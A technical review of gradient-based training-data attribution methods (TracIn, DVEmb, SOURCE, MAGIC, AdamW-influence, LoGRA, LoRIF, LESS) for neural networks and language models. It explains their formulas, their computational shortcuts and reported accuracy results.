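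$$e_s(z)=\eta_s\,g_s(z)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\;\sum_{\tilde z\in B_t}\big(g_t(\tilde z)\cdot g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(\tilde z)$$

where $B_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$. The formula has no factor $1/b$ because Wang and colleagues add the gradients in a minibatch instead of averaging them. The algorithm starts with the last step, where the embedding is just the gradient times the learning rate, and works backwards.

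The subtraction lowers an early document's influence when later documents have similar gradients, since the model could have learned the same material from them. An early document about quantum computing, for example, keeps more of its influence if no similar documents follow.

The Hessian estimate can be inaccurate because it becomes very small for examples the model already fits. If a two-class classifier with one weight gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the true curvature is 0.09 times the squared input, but the estimate is only 0.01 times the squared input. These errors average out if one in ten such examples really has the other label, but not if the model has memorised its training data.

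Wang and colleagues tested DVEmb on a small MNIST network by retraining it with individual images left out of either the last epoch or all three. In both cases, DVEmb's scores had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, while influence-function scores had a very weak one.

They then applied it to Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. After training, the method computed embeddings for 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient implementation of influence functions. It was faster mainly because it reused gradients saved during training, whereas influence functions need a new gradient for every example from the finished model. Both methods stored compressed gradients and used about 170 gigabytes of disk space each.

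Text from the first part of training had a very high average influence on the final model, after adjusting for the learning rate. The average then dropped for a long stretch before gradually rising again towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain that gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly, so later training does not erase the early effects. Part of this pattern could come from the method, because small gradients also make the estimated Hessian small, which lowers the estimate of how much later training erases.

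However, an experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the pattern. They trained the model on minibatches of text chosen to match validation data. Choosing the text only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing it throughout, and took less than a fifth of the computation for selection. Choosing it only during the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement.

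DVEmb can also rank an exact copy of the test example below other text. In one test, GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia articles and the test passage was about a military video game. After one epoch, the top-ranked training passage was a similar one about the history of a war. The exact copy ranked first only after the second and third epochs. TracIn's self-influence score can't decline during training, because every use of an example adds a positive amount to it.

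### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments. Its main assumption, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, is that curvature and gradients are stationary and independent within each segment.

 The same paper, from 2025, also notes that methods which follow the training run, unlike influence functions, do not need it to converge.

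Under this assumption, the long product of factors has a simple form. For one parameter with curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps builds up new influence in proportion to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

and keeps a fraction $e^{-\eta K h}$ of the influence from earlier segments.

Suppose training has two segments of 50 steps each, with a learning rate of 0.1, and an example is used only in the first. If the curvature is 0.01 in the first segment and 1 in the second, the example builds up an influence of 4.9 in the first segment, but only 0.7% of it, or 0.03, remains after the second. If the curvatures are swapped, the example builds up an influence of 0.99, and 95% of it, or 0.94, remains. An influence function uses only the final curvature, so it gives 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

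Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most experiments. This takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation, because SOURCE repeats the calculation at every checkpoint. It does not require a record of when training used each example, since it estimates the average effect over random minibatches.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by training on random subsets of the data, often half of it, and comparing the results with predictions made by adding up the scores of individual examples. The models ranged from small image networks to GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE's predictions had a higher rank correlation with the results than those of TracIn, influence functions and TRAK. When they combined scores from ten runs, SOURCE was still best on every task except CIFAR-10.

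Whether TracIn or influence functions did better depended on how long the networks trained. Influence functions did better on the standard tasks, but TracIn did better when the networks trained for only three epochs on noisy data. SOURCE did best in both situations. It also did well at tracing predictions back to the first dataset when networks trained on two datasets in sequence.

All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, an effect that chance differences between training runs can hide. So good results for large groups don't show that any one example's score is accurate.

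### MAGIC: the exact derivative

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the whole training run as a function that takes a weight for each training example, normally 1, and returns the final loss on a test example. They compute the exact derivative of this loss with respect to each example weight, without approximating the Hessian or dividing training into segments. The calculation also covers optimisers such as Adam, because it tracks everything the optimiser stores between steps as well as the model's parameters.

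They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so chance plays no part in the differences between runs.

The MAGIC paper tested its method by removing random 1% subsets of the training examples and retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their order. Some of its advantage may come from what the test measured, because several of the older methods estimate an average over many training runs.

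An exact derivative still describes only a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example changes the weight from 1 to 0. The derivative predicts the effect of removal accurately if the loss changes almost linearly between those values. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be "smooth", so that small changes in these weights do not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition, although a modified recipe often can. The method may therefore be unreliable for a model already trained with a standard recipe.

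### Why AdamW breaks the formula

SGD-influence and DVEmb assume plain SGD, but most modern models train with AdamW. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use the SGD formula as a stand-in. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues measured how much error this causes. They sort the errors into three groups:

- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, for instance a different optimiser, data order or learning-rate schedule.
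- **Algorithm errors** come from approximations, mainly the assumption that small changes in the parameters have proportional effects.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from graphics processors that do not give exactly the same result every time. Retraining suffers from these too, and they were comparatively small.

Getting the optimiser wrong was the most important configuration error. The data order and learning rates are easy to get right because the training log records them.

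AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of the squared gradient ($v$). At each step it shrinks the parameter slightly and moves it by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$, with a correction for the first few steps. Suppose the two examples in the first minibatch have gradients of 3 and 1 for some parameter. Their average is 2, and AdamW divides it by its own size, so the parameter moves by the learning rate. If we leave out the second example but still divide by two, the average is 1.5 and the parameter moves by the same amount. The SGD formula predicts a difference of half the learning rate, but the actual difference at this step is zero.

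Leaving out the example still matters, because it changes both running averages and therefore the later steps. The corrected method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient and follows the consequences for the parameters and both averages. At each later step, the changes in the averages are

$$\delta m_t=\beta_1\,\delta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,H_t\delta_t$$

$$\delta v_t=\beta_2\,\delta v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot H_t\delta_t$$

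where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, $g_t$ is the minibatch gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor of 2 comes from differentiating the square. Together, these changes determine the next shift in the parameters. Following three quantities instead of one takes about three times as much computation and working memory.

### How accurate the corrected scores are

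Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with TSLOO by repeating training without selected examples, using 200 for the MNIST networks and 50 for the language models. The language models are small and old by current standards. The table shows the rank correlations for models trained with AdamW at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
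|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was better in every case, but the relative improvements can be misleading. The largest improvement, 500%, was for the convolutional network at the high learning rate, where the corrected scores were still nearly useless. The gains for GPT-2 matter more because they turned a weak ranking into a fairly good one.

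The correction helps only if the model was trained with AdamW. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

These accuracy tests used the DVEmb implementation of SGD-influence and did not include TracIn. TracIn also assumes SGD steps, so it has the same mismatch with AdamW, but the table doesn't show how closely its scores would match TSLOO.

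### Early examples are the hardest to trace

Once the estimate accounted for the optimiser, most of the remaining error came from estimating the shift in the parameters. A higher learning rate increases this error because each step moves the parameters further from the point where the approximation is accurate. Each remaining training step also adds to the error.

When Deng and colleagues doubled the amount of training text for GPT-2, and with it the number of steps, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. In the MNIST networks, the method ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly near the end of training at all three learning rates.

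Scores for the beginning of a long run are therefore the least reliable. This casts doubt on the finding that the earliest text had an especially large influence on Pythia-410M, because the scores behind it depend on the longest chains of approximations and on the SGD formula. The text-selection experiment is better evidence that early data is important.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. At step $t$, the new error in parameter $i$ is roughly proportional to

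$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The first term comes from changes in the curvature of the loss, and the second from AdamW's division by the square root of $v$. Both contain the square of the shift an example causes in the parameters, so doubling that shift roughly quadruples the error. The scores may therefore be least accurate for the most influential examples.

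The sum of these errors over the remaining steps had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, across 4,992 examples in each of four MNIST experiments. An auditor could use this sum to decide which scores to check by retraining. But it estimates the error in the parameters, and an example with a large parameter error may still have an accurate score for a particular test loss.

### Choosing data with a short look-ahead

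If errors accumulate with every step, forecasting a few steps ahead may be more useful than forecasting the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this by choosing training data. At each step, they drew a group of candidate examples, estimated how much each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trained on those with the highest estimates. With $K=0$ and plain SGD, this estimate is a single TracIn term. At its largest, $K$ covers all the remaining steps.

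The offline version of this selection method traces a complete run, selects the best examples and trains again from the start. Online AdamW-influence matched or beat it in all four settings. The look-ahead was ten steps for the fully connected MNIST network, five for the convolutional one and only two for Llama 3.2-1B.

They fine-tune Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate data and report its *perplexity* on a set of question-answering examples. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability.

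| Selection method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 |

TracIn also had the highest perplexity in the other seven comparisons, which varied the share of data kept, the fine-tuning method and the evaluation data. The fairest comparison is with offline AdamW-influence, which also selects data from a completed run. That method accounts for both later training steps and the optimiser, so the results don't show which omission raised TracIn's perplexity more.

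The advantage of online selection was sometimes very small. When the software kept 80% of the data instead of half, test perplexity was 1.933 online and 1.939 offline, a difference well within the reported variation. Besides its shorter forecasts, online selection has the advantage of scoring examples with the model being trained. The offline method uses scores from an earlier run, which may not suit the new one.

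A test on the fully connected MNIST network better isolates the effect of look-ahead length. Deng and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps at three learning rates. The best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, as expected if forecasts stay accurate for longer when the steps are smaller. Since 25 was the longest they tried, the best value at the lowest learning rate could be higher. They did not include $K=0$ in this test, so it is unclear how much any look-ahead improves on the immediate effect that TracIn measures.

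## Shortcuts that make tracing affordable in large models

Every method from TracIn to AdamW-influence needs per-example gradients, and each gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 28 GB at four bytes per number. Storing the gradients for a million training examples would take 28 million GB at every checkpoint.

Recomputing the training gradients for each batch of queries avoids storing them but takes a long time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions that recomputes the training gradients, stored 2.1 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB) and took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. LoGRA, which stores compressed gradients, took 211 seconds but needed 575 GiB.

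### Using only the last layer

The oldest shortcut is to ignore most of the network. Pruthi and colleagues used only the last layer for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text dataset. As in the self-influence formula, each entry of the gradient there is the error on one class $k$ times one of the layer's inputs $h_j$, the final activations. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$\sum_k\sum_j (p_k-y_k)\,h_j\,(p'_k-y'_k)\,h'_j=\big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big]\,\big[h\cdot h'\big]$$

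The double sum splits because each term is the product of one factor that depends only on the class and another that depends only on the activation. The first bracket measures how similar the two prediction errors are, and the second measures how similar the final activations are. In the toy classifier at its starting weights, the cats (2, 1) and (1, 1) have an error product of 0.378 and an input product of 3. Multiplying these gives 1.13, which is also the dot product of the full gradients.

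A last layer with 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights, but this formula needs only 3,048 numbers per example. The factorisation is exact, so any distortion comes from leaving out the other layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks that plant harmful training examples are clearly visible in the last layer, while others are visible only in the first layer of the same kind of network.

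The factorisation also works for other linear layers, with the gradient at the layer's output in place of the prediction error. For text, each gradient is a sum over token positions, so the product compares every position in one text with every position in the other, which becomes slow for long texts. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that estimates the resources needed for each layer and chooses whether to keep the factors or build the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factors of a 128-token text take up 1 million numbers and the full gradient takes up 17 million. At 2,048 tokens, both take the same space.

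### The argument for word embeddings

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) object to using the last layer because of what they call the cancellation effect. Suppose ten examples each push a parameter up by 1 and ten others each push it down by 1. The parameter ends where it started, but all 20 examples can get large influence scores through it. They measure cancellation by adding up the sizes of all the examples' pushes on a group of parameters and dividing by the distance the parameters moved.

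They tested the idea on a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Its 102 bias parameters, constants added to a layer's outputs, had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights. They then removed a test article's top proponents, retrained the network, and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. They repeated this with the top opponents, whose removal should raise that probability. Leaving the biases out of the TracIn score increased the average fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

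With scores from the first layer, removing proponents lowered the probability by 0.077 and removing opponents raised it by 0.045, about as good as with all layers together. With scores from the last layer, removing proponents lowered the probability by only 0.016, and removing opponents lowered it by 0.032 when it should have raised it.

In a language model, the first layer holds the word embeddings. A text's gradient is zero for the embedding of every word it does not contain, so the embedding version of TracIn adds up gradient products over the words that two texts share. The result still reflects context, because the gradient passes back through all the higher layers before it reaches the embedding. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the gradient product for the word "not" was 0.34 for two sentence pairs that used it as a negation and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed,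 and −0.05 when one pair used it in "not only".

The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct class after removing proponents (P) or opponents (O). The word-overlap score replaces activation similarity with a count-based measure of shared words. For MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the embedding score used only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text.

| Data and model | Last layer, P / O | Word overlap, P / O | Embeddings, P / O |
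|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.100 / 0.149 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.166 / 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.198 / 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | −0.030 / 0.033 |

Embeddings did best in every row. On the first two datasets, part of their advantage seems to come from finding texts with the same words, since the crude word-overlap score also beat the last layer. This does not explain the MNLI result, where word overlap had almost no effect.

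Texts that share no meaningful words can still influence each other through the start and end markers that the model adds to every input. When Yeh and colleagues scored only the tenth of the toxic-comment data with the least word overlap, embeddings still beat the last layer, but the effects were small (−0.018 against −0.006 for proponents). They saw an effect only when they kept the embeddings fixed during training. They also warn that their findings about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

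### Later results favour the middle layers

More recent experiments support the criticism of the last layer but not the cancellation explanation. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added label noise to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence on validation data, then trained again. Computing influence from the classification layer generally gave the worst results. But the cancellation ratio was only weakly correlated with accuracy after retraining (between −0.3 and 0.3 across groups of layers).

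Embeddings were the best choice for TracIn only on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. TracIn worked best with the first eight attention layers on Mistral 7B and with layers 7 to 13 on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Using the best layers instead of the worst improved Mistral's accuracy by 10–15%. On Llama-3.2 1B, however, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random. The goal of these experiments was to find examples that harm performance across a whole validation set, while Yeh and colleagues explained single predictions, so the best layer may also depend on the task.

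The amount of computation a gradient requires also depends on the layer. An embedding gradient takes little storage, but computing it requires a backward pass through the whole network, because the pass starts at the output. Gradients for the last layers require much less computation. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. The paper tests whether the gradients can predict which mathematics problems a model will newly solve after training. Two blocks gave an AUROC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight improved little on four. With four blocks, processing 939,343 fine-tuning examples took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

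### Why random projection preserves dot products

Random projection compresses the gradient while keeping information from all the chosen layers. Each stored number is a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's entries. Suppose two examples have gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3), whose dot product is 5. We choose a random sign for each position, add up the signed entries of each gradient, and multiply the two sums. If the signs are equal, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. If they differ, it is 1 × (−2) = −2. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 5, which equals the dot product.

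This works for gradients of any length. Multiplying the two sums produces matching terms $g_i g'_i$, which keep their sign, and cross terms $g_i g'_j$, which are positive as often as negative and average to zero. A single random mixture gives a very noisy estimate, so the software computes many mixtures and averages their products. Pruthi and colleagues use normally distributed random numbers instead of signs, and the same argument holds.

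Projecting each gradient down to 16,384 numbers shrinks it from 28 GB to 64 KB, so the gradients for a million examples fit in about 66 GB. These compressed training gradients can be reused for any number of queries, as long as each test gradient goes through the same projection.

This shortcut adds noise to the estimated cosines. If two gradients are at right angles, their estimated cosine typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of mixtures. With 16,384 mixtures, this is 0.008. But among a million unrelated training examples, the highest estimated cosine will be almost five times as large, nearly 0.04. If the influential examples have cosines below 0.04, unrelated ones can outrank them.

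The projection also needs a matrix of 16,384 times 7 billion random numbers, which is far larger than the model. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by compressing the two factors of a layer's gradient separately. Projecting each factor to 128 numbers and multiplying the results gives a 128 × 128 table, which also has 16,384 entries, without forming the full gradient. LoGRA does this for every layer it uses.

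But compressing the factors separately adds noise. Suppose two single-token examples have activations with a cosine of 0.5 and output gradients at right angles, so the true gradient product is zero. By our calculation, the typical error in the gradient cosine is about 0.045, compared with 0.008 for a full projection to the same size. Errors in different layers partly average out, but we can't judge the accuracy of the scores from the stored size alone.

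### LoRIF: storing a table as two lists

LoRIF compresses LoGRA's tables further. It approximates each table by the product of one column and one row, so a 128 × 128 table takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The approximation is exact for a single token, whose gradient is already such a product. The gradient of a longer text is a sum of many such products, and the approximation keeps only the strongest pattern in that sum. This often works because the gradients of neural networks tend to have a few dominant patterns.

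Li and colleagues use the saved space for larger projections. Making a table four times as large only doubles its storage, and the larger tables improved the scores more than keeping four patterns per table did. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA spent 96% of its query time loading gradients from disk. Storing two lists per table cut the total query time from 211 seconds to 11, and a compressed estimate of the curvature cut it to 7.

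The accuracy test compared predictions from the summed scores with the results of retraining GPT-2 small on subsets of the data. GradDot is a TracIn-style score that uses only the final checkpoint.

| Method | Rank correlation | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, small | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
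| GradDot | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

GradDot and LoGRA used projections of the same size, so the large gap between them comes from LoGRA's curvature correction. In this test, leaving out the correction hurt the results far more than LoRIF's compression did. The result does not show how well TracIn would do with several checkpoints from earlier in training.

The curvature correction changes the ranking of examples as well as the size of their scores, as the rank correlations of 0.312 and 0.058 show. This casts doubt on the argument of Reddy and colleagues, who combine LoRIF's storage with a plain gradient product and consider the correction unnecessary because they only need to rank examples. A plain product may still be good enough for choosing data, which is a different task from predicting the result of retraining.

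The largest test of LoRIF used Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF stored 334 GiB in total, or about 94 KB per example, while the uncompressed gradient for a single example would take 280 GB. It processed 1,000 queries in 223 seconds.

Retraining a model of this size on many subsets was infeasible, so Li and colleagues trained it for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. This *tail-patch score* was 0.177% for LoGRA, which used 1,815 GiB, and 0.262% for LoRIF. A larger version of LoRIF reached 0.391% with 1,335 GiB. The test measures the examples' immediate effect on the finished model, so it gives weaker evidence than retraining would that they influenced the original run.

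On OLMo-3-7B, GradDot scored 0.411% and LoGRA scored 0.546%, a smaller gap than in the retraining test. This is plausible because a gradient product estimates the immediate effect of one training step.

Computing the stored gradients still requires a forward and backward pass over every training example. Li and colleagues shortened long texts to reduce this computation. They have not tested LoRIF on a full pretraining dataset, which would be far larger than a fine-tuning set.

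### When large gradients fill every list

Even with these shortcuts, examples with large gradients can still dominate the results. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. An ordinary training example has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the test gradient, while a mislabelled one has a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.1. Their dot products with the test gradient are 0.8 and 2.0, so the mislabelled example ranks higher. It will also outrank ordinary examples for many other test examples, because its gradient needs only a slight alignment with theirs to produce a large dot product. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that, for this reason, gradient-based methods can give all test examples of a class nearly identical lists of top training examples.

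Cosine similarity corrects this by dividing the product by both gradients' lengths. Renormalised influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed, also removes the length of the gradient from the score. Applied at each checkpoint, the cosine version of TracInCP is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z')}{\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z')\rVert}$$

When only one checkpoint is used, dividing by the test gradient's length divides every score by the same number, so the ranking for that test example stays the same. The division does affect the ranking when several checkpoints are used, because it gives more weight to checkpoints where the test gradient is small.

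Unlike a dot product, a cosine does not estimate a change in loss. Suppose the gradients of two training examples have lengths of 1 and 0.01, and both have a cosine of 0.9 with a test gradient of length 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an SGD step on the first example lowers the test loss by about 0.09 and a step on the second by about 0.0009. TracIn was originally justified by its scores adding up to approximately the total fall in loss, and cosine scores don't do this. If an outlier did move the model a long way, its cosine score won't reflect that.

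In the last layer of a two-class classifier, normalisation removes the size of the prediction errors from the score. All the errors lie along one line, so the cosine between two of them is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. The score is therefore the cosine between the final activations, multiplied by 1 or −1. It finds similar examples regardless of how large the model's errors on them were.

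Vitel and Chhabra found no consistent winner. Cosine scores were among the best on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where plain TracIn came second, but on Mistral 7B TracIn was in the top group and cosine ranked below it. Voting also limits large scores, by having each layer and each validation example vote for the training examples it ranks as least influential. On Mistral, voting moved last-layer TracIn from 12th place among the combinations tested to a tie for first. It made cosine scores worse, perhaps because they had already removed the differences in size. The last layer's poor results may therefore be partly due to how researchers average the scores.

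### How much accuracy the savings cost

Liu and colleagues tested several methods against TSLOO, the measured effect of removing an example from one training step. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 sequences of 128 tokens each, in 16 AdamW steps. They then repeated the training 50 times, each time without one randomly chosen sequence, and recorded the change in loss on 64 validation sequences. For each validation sequence, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes, then averaged the 64 results.

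For AdamW-influence, Liu and colleagues keep only the gradient entries for a random selection of parameters in each layer. They do this ten times with different selections and average the scores. They cannot use ordinary random projection because it mixes the parameters together, while AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient separately.

The table gives each correlation, followed by the seconds needed to score all 64 validation sequences on one B200 processor. A dash means the method exceeded the memory or disk limits.

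| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 / 1,137 s | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries | 0.762 / 28 s | 0.639 / 103 s | 0.633 / 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries | 0.680 / 10 s | 0.526 / 51 s | 0.437 / 73 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833 / 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 / 846 s | 0.275 / 28,026 s | – |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 / 17 s | 0.434 / 447 s | 0.402 / 3,444 s |
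| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 / 15 s | 0.420 / 50 s | 0.303 / 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.523 / 34 s | 0.332 / 289 s | 0.374 / 368 s |

The comparison does not include plain TracIn or GradDot. The most similar method it includes is TrackStar, which compares projected gradients from the finished model but adds a curvature correction. TrackStar's correlations are well below those of AdamW-influence with 8,192 entries, and it was also slower on all three models.

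For GPT-2, keeping 8,192 entries per layer made AdamW-influence 40 times faster but lowered the correlation by 0.083. Projection made EK-FAC slightly more accurate on GPT-2 but clearly less accurate on OLMo-3-7B. Some differences in speed come from the software. EK-FAC in another library, Bergson, had similar correlations on the two smaller models but took about ten times as long.

The training runs were very short and used a low learning rate, the conditions in which Deng, Hu and colleagues found AdamW-influence most accurate. The correlation of 0.633 after 16 steps therefore probably overstates the correlation to expect in a pretraining run of many thousands of steps.

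Liu and colleagues included GradDot in a separate speed test, with compressed gradients and sequences of 512 tokens. On four H200 processors, GradDot scored 613 training sequences per second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 337 for EK-FAC. For a model with 110 billion parameters, the rates were 6.9 and 5.6. GradDot loses most of its speed advantage in the larger model, probably because the forward and backward passes take up most of the time for both methods. At 6.9 sequences per second, scoring a million sequences would take about 40 hours.

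## Tests on language models: whether the highest-ranked examples matter

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to check its influence scores usually takes too much compute, so researchers more often test the scores by using them. They train on the highest-ranked examples, search the training data for the source of a fact, or remove the examples that seem responsible for an unwanted behaviour. These tests show whether a ranking is useful, but it can be hard to tell why it worked, because texts with similar gradients often also share a format, length or topic.

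### How LESS chooses fine-tuning data

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. A developer may have hundreds of thousands of pairs but only a handful of examples of the ability the model most needs. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) ranks the pairs with an adapted version of TracIn and trains on the top 5%.

TracIn needs checkpoints from a training run, but here the run depends on which pairs the developer selects. LESS gets around this with a short warm-up run on random data:

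1. Train the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each epoch. To reduce computation, use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate the step that the Adam optimiser would take on each training pair, and compress it by random projection.
3. Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as one school subject, and compress the averages in the same way.
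4. Calculate the cosine between each training step and each subtask's average, multiply it by the learning rate, and add up the results for the four checkpoints. Each pair keeps its highest score across the subtasks.
5. Train the final model on the highest-scoring 5% of the pairs.

For a training pair $z$ and a subtask $j$, the score is

$$\text{LESS}(z,j)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\eta_i\cos\big(\bar g_i(j),\,u_i(z)\big)$$

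where $\bar g_i(j)$ is the subtask's average gradient at checkpoint $i$ and $u_i(z)$ is the Adam step on the training pair. LESS uses the Adam step for the training pair because a plain gradient would misstate how Adam moves the parameters. The warm-up run supplies the running averages that Adam needs. The cosine replaces TracIn's dot product because the dot product strongly favoured short answers, which made the selected data worse.

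Xia, Malladi and colleagues selected training data from a pool of about 270,000 pairs for three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The models are old by current standards. Each cell in the table lists three scores, from training on a random 5% of the pool, on the 5% chosen by LESS, and on the whole pool.

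| Model | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases and beat training on the full dataset in five. It led random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points, somewhat less than the "2 to 5 points" in the paper's text. On Llama-2-7B, it also beat BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was at most 1.1 points better than random selection.

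On Llama-2-7B, nearly all of the method's gain over random selection depended on the warm-up run. The full method reached an average score of 49.3, compared with 46.2 when the gradients came from the original model, without the warm-up, and 46.0 for random selection. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, but a developer can reuse them for any number of targets.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues concluded that LESS finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a question in Bengali about a passage, BM25 selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. But the English question probably resembles the target in the form of its answer as well as in the reasoning it needs, so this case can't show which similarity LESS detected.

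### The same skill or the same answer format?

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated skill from format by writing the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading, school mathematics, science and computer code. Two formats ask for a judgement such as "True" or "Yes", four ask for the label of one of four options, and one asks for an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Any two datasets could share a benchmark, a type of format, both or neither.

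They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosines between every example in one dataset and every example in the other. Gradients within a dataset also vary, which lowers this average, so they divided it by a measure of how well each dataset's gradients agree with one another:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between the datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each. If the average is 0.1 between the datasets and 0.25 within each, the corrected alignment is 0.4.

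Different benchmarks in the same type of format had a corrected alignment of about 0.4. The same benchmark in two types of format had an alignment of about 0, no higher than between unrelated datasets. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints to finished chatbots.

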